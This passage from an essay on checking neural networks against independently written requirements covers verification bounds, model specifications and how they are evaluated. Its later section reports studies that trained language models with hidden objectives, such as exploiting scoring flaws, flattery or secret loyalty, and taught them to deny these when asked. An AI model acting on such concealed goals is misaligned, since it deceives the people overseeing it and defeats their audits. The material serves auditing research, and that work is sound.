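2. Enclose these activations in a continuous region, which also contains combinations that no tested sentence produced.
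3. Use a verification tool to find a number δ such that, everywhere in the region, no component of the replacement's output differs from the original's by more than δ.
4. Search the region for the largest difference that actually occurs, to see how much of δ comes from the tool's caution.

For an early layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved that the autoencoder's error stays below 1. Synonyms cause changes of similar size in the model's own activations, so this limit is not very tight. The proved limits were larger for later layers. The largest differences found by searching also grew, so the verification tool's overestimates can't fully explain the increase. When they retrained one autoencoder to reduce the gap, its proved limit fell by about 90%.

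The layers have not yet been joined into a proof for a whole model. That requires every output one layer can produce to lie inside the region verified for the next, but at layer 6 of GPT-2 the verified region was about five times too small.

These bounds secure only the fidelity link, since their calculation includes no requirement. Ladner and Althoff imagine a safety auditor who blocks a request when features related to growing pathogens are active. For a sentence about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment, they found that four of the eight strongest features in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B concerned biology. Within the region defined by synonyms, they found a point where all four had dropped out of the top eight. A tight bound would give the auditor more reason to trust that the features reflect the model's computation. But whether the model should answer the request depends on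 laboratory safety and the developer's policy, and a model that gives dangerous help could have a perfectly faithful replacement.

### Requirements for general-purpose models

Nobody can write a complete specification S for a general-purpose model, which is a serious objection to the whole approach. Gross and colleagues' method accepts any measure of performance that someone can specify formally, but there is no exact definition of a helpful or honest answer as there is of the largest of four numbers. Without an S, analysts have only the fidelity link, however good their description is. Where a developer could get a broader specification is a separate problem.

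A requirement doesn't have to cover everything a model does, though. People can say exactly which quotation mark should close a quotation or what 226 minus 68 is, even when the model that answers can also write poetry. Cordeiro and colleagues list several kinds of property that engineers can already formalise. One is robustness, which verification tools checked around images of handwritten digits. Its general form is:

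if the distance from x to x′ is at most ε, then the distance from f(x) to f(x′) is at most δ

Another kind of requirement is equivalence, which means that two networks must give nearly the same output. A developer could use it to compare a new version of a network with an old one. A third kind is a set of rules from a particular field, such as the collision-avoidance properties in ACAS Xu. Robustness and equivalence are easy to state for many networks because they don't specify the right answer, but for the same reason a network can have either property and still be wrong.

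Even narrow properties can be awkward to write down. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the standard language for verification queries handles only one network at a time and can't refer to neurons inside it, so engineers can't use it directly to compare a network with a separate replacement. Engineers also usually lack an exact definition of the inputs a network will receive in use, so specifications tend to cover only small regions around known examples, as they did for the digits.

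*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg et al., 2026) uses language models to translate plain-English requirements into queries that existing tools can check. One requirement is that a credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50. Another is that an image classifier should identify a bird correctly even if something hides its beak. For the bird requirement, a second model has to find the beak in each photograph before the verifier can test what happens when those pixels change.

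The language models identified the relevant object and action in 85% to 100% of cases, but the best single setting found the object in the bird photographs only 55% of the time. The method therefore has the user approve the marked area, because even a valid proof would be useless if it were about the wrong part of the picture.

The translation can also change the requirement. The English sentence requires the network to classify the bird correctly, but the formal query checks only whether the classification stays the same when the beak is hidden. A network that mistakes a sparrow for a finch passes if it makes the same mistake with the beak hidden.

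## What an independent intended design must supply

A proof that a network meets a requirement is useful only if the requirement is a good one, and the requirement has to come from somewhere other than the network. For a network trained to find the largest of four numbers, mathematics already provides the definition. An independent standard is harder to find for a model that takes payments or answers medical questions, and some obvious sources are less independent of the model than they seem.

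### Five tests

A statement can serve as an independent intended design for a model if it passes five tests:

1. **Origin:** nobody worked out its content by examining the model.
2. **Errors:** a mistake in the model need not appear in the statement too.
3. **Authority:** someone entitled to decide what the model should do has set or approved it.
4. **Failure:** some possible behaviour of the model would break it.
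5. **Detail:** competent people who apply it to a particular case can agree on whether the model complied.

The collision-avoidance network must advise a strong turn at least 35 seconds before a collision. This rule passes all five tests if experts took the figure from pilots' response times and the aviation authority approved it. The 25-second rule that analysts recovered from the network fails the tests for origin and errors, and adopting it would give it authority without fixing either failure.

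A statement can also fail just one of these tests. A committee that has never seen the network might write "the network shall respond to each encounter as it has learned to", which no network could violate. A network could violate "the network shall give pilots enough warning", but that statement doesn't settle whether 30 seconds is enough.

#### A misreading shared by code and emulator

Two programs can share errors even when they look separate. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, examined his restaurant's payment software, which Claude models had written. For testing, he used an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company Finix without moving real money. The emulator came from the same author and the same family of models as the payment software.

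Each request for a charge carries a unique key, so that sending the request twice doesn't charge the customer twice. When Finix receives a repeated key, it replies with an error message that identifies the existing payment. The payment software looked for the identifier in a particular field of that message, and the emulator always put it there.

Dubray's audit used a formal model of the system, a tool that explored every state the model could reach, and test runs against the emulator. It found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. In two test runs, the software recorded payments of $16.80 against orders of $21.80 and marked the orders as paid. The audit was therefore well worth doing, even with a flawed emulator.

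The audit could not reveal that Finix puts the identifier in a different field. Dubray discovered this by sending one repeated key to Finix's test service. The payment software didn't recognise the reply, so a series of recovery steps could never run against that service. The finding applies to the version of Finix's interface that the restaurant uses, and a test service may differ from the live one. But Finix decides the format of its messages, so on this point its service was a better standard than anything Dubray or Claude could write.

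The same project shows why authority matters. An early repair refunded some customers automatically. Dubray removed the automatic refunds because the till could not restrict refunds to particular employees, and he wanted them to require a separate login. Nobody could have learned from the code or the formal model who was allowed to issue refunds.

### Where an intended design can come from

The table applies the tests to four sources that developers commonly have.

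| Source | Origin | Errors | Authority | Failure | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The environment and possible harms | Separate, unless the same people misjudged a hazard | Safety engineers and regulators | Possible | Good for limits, poor for general conduct |
| Domain theory | Mathematics, statutes, clinical evidence | Separate for arithmetic, sometimes shared in medicine | Strong in law, mixed in medicine | Possible | Nearly complete for arithmetic, patchy elsewhere |
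| Training objective and data | The developer's choices | Largely shared | Only if the developer declares it a requirement | Possible | Exact, but often about the wrong thing |
| Published statement of intended behaviour | The developer's decisions, partly informed by existing models | Partly shared | The developer | Possible | Uneven |

#### Hazard analysis

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) sets out a procedure for systems that learn by trial and error. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. A hazard study found that about 20 time steps in those zones could put the goods at substantial risk, so the engineers set the limit at 20. They also required a probability of at least 0.6 that the vehicle would arrive before its energy ran out.

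The engineers set these figures before training. They had to word the requirements without assuming any particular technology, so the same limits would apply to a hand-programmed controller. A separate team then writes the plan for verifying the trained vehicle. This procedure does well on origin, errors and authority.

Even so, one of the requirements is hard to apply. It sets a limit of 0.1 on the probability that the vehicle hits the obstacle "on any mission". This could mean that the vehicle may hit the obstacle in up to one mission in ten, or that the chance of any collision during its whole service must stay below one in ten. A vehicle that only just met the first, looser reading would have a 65% chance of at least one collision in ten missions.

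Hazard analysts can learn about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe engineers who add a fire-suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, then have to consider what happens if the suppression system fails and report the new hazard to the people responsible for the requirements. Analysts who find a dangerous shortcut in a network, such as the hospital marker in the chest X-rays, can do the same.

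#### Domain theory

Arithmetic is the easiest case. The answer to 226 minus 68 doesn't depend on any model, and someone only has to settle conventions such as what to do with remainders.

Law has clear authority, but some laws are more precise than others. A tax rate lets people calculate exactly what is owed, but lawyers may disagree about what a duty to act "reasonably" requires until a court rules. The developer also has to say which country's law applies.

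In medicine, a standard may share a model's errors even if nobody looked at the model to write it. Suppose a language model learned an outdated drug dose from a popular textbook, and a reviewer checks its answer in the same textbook. The answer will match even though the dose is wrong. Current trial results would be a better standard, because the textbook's mistake can't affect them.

#### Training objective and data

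A developer chooses the training objective before the model exists, so the objective usually originates independently of the model. But the model tends to share the objective's errors, because training transfers errors in the data and the objective to the model, including a simulator's wrong warning time.

Imrie and colleagues advise engineers to assume that the reward, the score used in trial-and-error learning, shows little about a system's overall behaviour beyond whether it is learning. They find the objective useful earlier, because engineers who try to write the safety requirements into it can discover that a requirement conflicts with the main goal. For example, the delivery vehicle's shortest route may run through an unsafe zone.

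### Published statements of intended behaviour

Developers of general-purpose models increasingly publish what they want those models to do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does this in its Model Spec. The company announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Spec's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses that build on the model direct it within them, and users direct its work within the limits set by both.

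An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ranked its rules in five levels, from "root" rules that nobody can override down to "guidelines" that a user can override by implication. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. If two root rules conflict, the model should by default do nothing. The current version has an updated ranking.

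Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which in its January 2026 version is the company's "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Anthropic makes an exception for some specialised models that don't fully fit it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, while OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people who need to understand and debate how its models should behave.

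The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also calls for such a statement. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks report to the EU's AI Office how they intend each model to operate. The report covers intended behaviour but not intended circuits. It gives the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's message.

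#### Whether the models can fail

Models do not always follow these documents. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one prompt, a business tells the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and a user asks for three. The right response is one haiku. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%.

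There are few prompts for such a large document, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The marking also has a weakness like that of Dubray's emulator, because GPT-5 Thinking marked all the responses, including its own, and models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and marking guides. If these models misread a clause in the same way, a wrong response could pass. To guard against this, researchers reviewed every prompt and guide, and compared marks given using the guides with human judgements of sample responses.

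#### Whether the content comes from the model

A developer that knows its models well will write their intended design partly with their current behaviour in mind. OpenAI usually aims for its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do now. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the document.

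Changing the document may be sensible, because people often learn what they want by seeing what they get, but it can inflate a later score. Suppose a model breaks 15 of 100 clauses. The developer retrains it to comply with nine of them and rewrites the other six to match what the model does. The model now passes all 100, although its behaviour improved on only nine and the check is circular for the six rewritten clauses.

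Dated versions help outsiders notice this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarize four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The August revision removed outdated guidance for models that predate OpenAI's reasoning models.

### Training on the document

Developers also use these documents to train their models. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution in training, including to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Checking Claude against the constitution might therefore seem as circular as checking a network against a design recovered from it.

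Analysts who recover a design from a model copy any fault in the model into the document. Developers who train a model on a design document work in the other direction, and the model may not end up matching the document. Similarly, a programmer who has read a specification may still fail to implement it correctly, so it is worth testing her code against it.

Testing a model against the document can give a likelihood ratio well above 1. A model that violates the document in 15% of cases will pass 20 randomly chosen new cases only about 4% of the time (0.85^20), while a fully compliant model will always pass. By Bayes' rule, passing all 20 therefore makes the odds of full compliance, relative to a 15% failure rate, about 26 times higher.

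The test cases must be new, since a model may have memorised good responses to the prompts it saw in training. But even new cases won't reveal a fault in the constitution itself. If the constitution contains an unwise instruction, training may well teach Claude to follow it, and Claude will then pass a test based on that instruction.

Sometimes the document is written before any model is trained on it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully meet the October 2026 version of its model guidelines and that it was exploring new training methods. Checking those models against that version is not circular, and it won't become circular after OpenAI trains on the guidelines, provided the text stays the same.

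### Conflicts and gaps in model specifications

Published statements are weakest on detail. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that such documents fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve costs, with no caveats.

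Twelve models from four companies responded. For each value, another model scored every response from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers measured how widely the scores varied. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 distinct scenarios.

Three models then judged whether the responses of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec of the time. In a random sample of scenarios, all five models failed 1.1% of the time. Where the five disagreed most with one another, the figure was several times higher:

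| Scenarios | All five OpenAI models fail |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the document is often at fault. If five quite different responses all break the rules, perhaps no response could satisfy them. In some cases, helping with a potentially dangerous request broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to assume the user means well.

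The judges often disagreed too. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Two judges gave opposite verdicts, and a person could defend either one. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the refusal compliant because an assistant may push back against something that harms the user's interests, while Claude 4 Sonnet found it non-compliant because users may have their own text transformed.

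A document can also be too coarse to separate good responses from mediocre ones. When someone in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. All of them passed, although some suggested safer ways for the person to protect themselves and others only refused.

Disagreement among models is indirect evidence about a document. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that models may disagree because their training differed, and that they may all resolve a real contradiction in the same way. So Xie and colleagues examined the text of a later Model Spec instead. They divided it into 405 rules, each with the conditions under which it applies, what it then requires, and its rank. They counted two rules of equal rank as inconsistent under this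 definition:

some realistic situation triggers both rules, and no response can satisfy both

A language model searched groups of related rules and reported 13 inconsistencies, of which the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains a syntax error, and wants only code in reply. One rule requires the model to change only what the user asked it to change, and another requires code to run. OpenAI responded positively when told of the five and began discussing them internally.

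Five confirmed conflicts among 405 rules is not many, though the search may have missed others. The October 2026 revision may have changed some of the rules involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show readers what to do in difficult cases.

A specification with a conflict or gap is no less independent, but an engineer can't use it to call a model right or wrong in the affected cases. She can still use the clauses that do decide cases, such as the one about the haiku.

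### Behaviour or mechanism

Nearly everything in these documents concerns behaviour. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and tries to keep technical details out of it, because they may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. Safety engineers tend to do the same. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against writing safety requirements as constraints in a working prototype, because this raises implementation questions too early. A requirement that prescribes a mechanism may also rule out a better one. If two networks gave the same output for every possible input, their users would have no reason to care which one they had.

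Critics of purely behavioural requirements reply that nobody can observe every output. The Pentium division bug affected about one in nine billion random divisions. To have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, a tester would need n random divisions, where

1 − (1 − 1/9,000,000,000)^n = 0.95

which gives an n of about 27 billion. A computer can do that many divisions, but judging 27 billion answers from a language model is another matter. Random tests also say little about unusual situations that hardly ever come up in them. OpenAI itself warns that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

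Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make the related complaint that many of AI developers' safety arguments amount to saying that testers found nothing wrong before release. Feakins and colleagues write that in aerospace, a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is just one step in the argument. They want developers to start from hazards and show how each decision reduced them.

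These points show that engineers often need to understand the mechanism, but not yet that they need requirements about it. When a tool can prove that a network behaves correctly on every input, as with ACAS Xu, knowing the mechanism adds nothing to the guarantee. Without such a tool, a recovered mechanism may supply the missing step in a two-link proof, but the final requirement can still be about behaviour. A requirement about the mechanism itself makes sense when people care about the reasons for a decision, or about what will happen when a part fails or the system changes.

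#### A loan decision

Suppose a bank requires that an applicant's sex have no causal effect on whether it offers a loan. Anyone who knows the bank's policy can write this before the network exists. The simplest version is about behaviour:

for every application x: decision(x marked female) = decision(x marked male)

A tester changes the entry for sex, leaves everything else alone, and sees whether the decision changes. But the network would pass this test if it ignored that entry, estimated the applicant's sex from her first name and shopping history, and lowered the score of anyone it classified as a woman. The bank can therefore add a requirement about the mechanism: no internal estimate of an applicant's sex may affect the decision. To check this, analysts must find any such estimate, alter it, and see whether the decision changes. They need a recovered mechanism for the check, but the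 requirement still comes from the bank.

A network can also meet a requirement on its behaviour while violating one on its internal circuits. For example, one circuit might take five points off every woman's score while another adds five back. Someone who cares only about behaviour could fairly say that the network treats nobody worse. But if retraining weakens the second circuit, women will start to lose points, so a bank that updates its network every month has good reason to forbid the first circuit even while the second cancels it out.

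The bank must also decide which causal routes to forbid. If women in its area earn less on average, and the network uses income, sex may affect loan decisions through income. Analysts can trace this route, but whether it is acceptable is a question for the law and the bank's policy.

#### Other requirements on structure

Engineers already write requirements of this kind for conventional systems. The aviation rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe limits how designers may arrange a system, regardless of how the system behaves in normal flight. In flight control, it would forbid software from pushing an aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. A company could likewise require that one customer's private data not influence the answers another customer receives.

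Some requirements on structure can apply to the system around the network instead of the network's internals. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that when engineers can establish only a little about one component, the system should have another to compensate, such as a guard that checks outputs as they appear. For the collision-avoidance network, a short conventional program could issue a strong turn at 35 seconds whenever the network has not. Engineers know how to verify such a program, so this requirement is easier to check than one about circuits.

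A requirement about circuits is often easier to write than to check. If analysts look for an internal estimate of sex and don't find one, the network may not have one, or the analysts may have missed it.

### Comparing an expected design with a recovered one

Software engineers had a use for intended mechanisms long before neural networks became common. Ornburn and Rugaber, in *Reverse Engineering*, describe a method in which engineers write down the design they expect to find in a program, recover the actual design from the code, and study the conflicts between the two. They found four ways to resolve a conflict:

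| What the engineer discovers | What she does |
|---|---|
| The program has an unexpected feature, or a variant of the expected behaviour | Changes the expected design |
| The program contains a mistake | Changes the program |
| The program does what she expected in a way she had not anticipated | Drops her guess about how it works |
| The program works as she guessed, but unrelated code hid the evidence | Keeps the guess and records what hid it |

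When a program conflicts with an independent intended design, the error may be in either one, and the engineer has to find out which. If the design was instead recovered from the program, only the recovered design can be corrected.

Ornburn and Rugaber tried the method on a telephone company's equipment, which regularly tested the cards that connect subscribers' lines. Each test needed several resources that other tasks also used. Sharing resources can cause deadlock, in which two tasks each hold something the other is waiting for, so neither can continue. The textbook remedy is for a task that can't get everything it needs to release what it has and give up. Ornburn and Rugaber guessed that the program did this and looked for the code that released each resource.

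They couldn't find where the program released two resources. Tracing the calls between procedures showed that a low-level procedure released one of them earlier than expected, so the program was fine and their guess about the details was wrong. The program never released the other resource on some paths, which appeared to be a real bug. Instead of finding its cause, a maintenance programmer had changed other parts of the system to take the resource back by force.

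An accurate description of the code would have left out the release, as the code did, without marking it as missing. Ornburn and Rugaber noticed the omission because they knew how programs should avoid deadlock. Their expected design was not wholly independent, since they had read a good deal of the code before writing the design, but the knowledge they used to find the bug came from outside the program.

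Engineers can do the same with a network. They might write, before anyone inspects the collision-avoidance network, that it should use both distance and closing speed. If analysts then find a circuit that uses only distance, the conflict is worth investigating even if the network has passed every test so far. Another circuit may handle speed, or the network may warn too late when an intruder approaches unusually fast. A subject matter expert can judge whether the difference matters.

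### Hidden objectives that researchers planted

When analysts recover a mechanism from an ordinary network, nobody can tell them whether it is the right one. Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by training a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it. The fourth, which did not, could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

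The researchers could check the teams' answers because they had planted the objective. Their record of that objective passes the origin test for this purpose because it came from their training plan, not from any team's analysis.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Further training taught the models not to confess when asked. The researchers checked that the training had worked, and found that every model displayed its behaviour more strongly than the model it was trained from. Without that check, an auditor who reported nothing unusual might have been right, because the training might have failed to produce the behaviour.

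Their auditor was an AI agent that questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A guess counted if it matched what the researchers had planted. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which a second model wrote varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's activations helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best prompting tools, and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. These results are a reason for caution about requirements that depend on finding something inside a model.

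The results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When a model learned it from documents describing the behaviour and underwent the weaker training against confession, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. Models that learned from example conversations were much harder to audit. A behaviour that arises by accident may differ from both, so these scores are only a rough guide to how well auditors would do with an ordinary model. An agent that correctly reported an accidental quirk would also have received no credit.

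An intended design can be fully independent of a system and still be a bad design. If a model's makers plant a secret loyalty in it, the model works exactly as they intended, but nobody should want to use it. A planted behaviour like this is a good standard for judging an auditor's report, but not for judging the model.

### Who checks the intended design

A sceptic may object that if a recovered design needs an intended design to check it, the intended design presumably needs something to check it too, and so on without end. If people have to stop somewhere, the sceptic may add, they might as well stop at the recovered design.

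The sceptic is right that intended designs need checking. The pilots' 35-second figure might come from a badly run trial, and Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in requirements. But an intended design can contain mistakes and still be useful, as long as they differ from the model's.

Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time. A written standard is also wrong on 10% of the questions, and its mistakes are independent of the network's. Both are right on 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82%. When they agree, the answer is right about 99% of the time (81/82). Somebody should investigate the 18% on which they disagree. If an analyst had instead copied the standard from the network, the two would agree on every question, but the answers would still be right only 90% of the time,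 and there would be no disagreements to show which ones to investigate.

Checking a model against an intended design is less effective when their mistakes are connected, as when the model and its reviewer use the same textbook. A third source with a different origin can then help, as Finix's test service did for Dubray.

The chain of checks can also rely on measurements or observations instead of documents. Experts can compare the 35 seconds with how quickly pilots respond in a simulator, and Dubray could look at what Finix sent back. Other questions, such as which employees may give refunds, end with a decision by someone entitled to make it. People can still measure badly or choose unwisely, and later evidence may lead them to revise the intended design. But a fault in the model doesn't automatically become a fault in the measurement or the decision.
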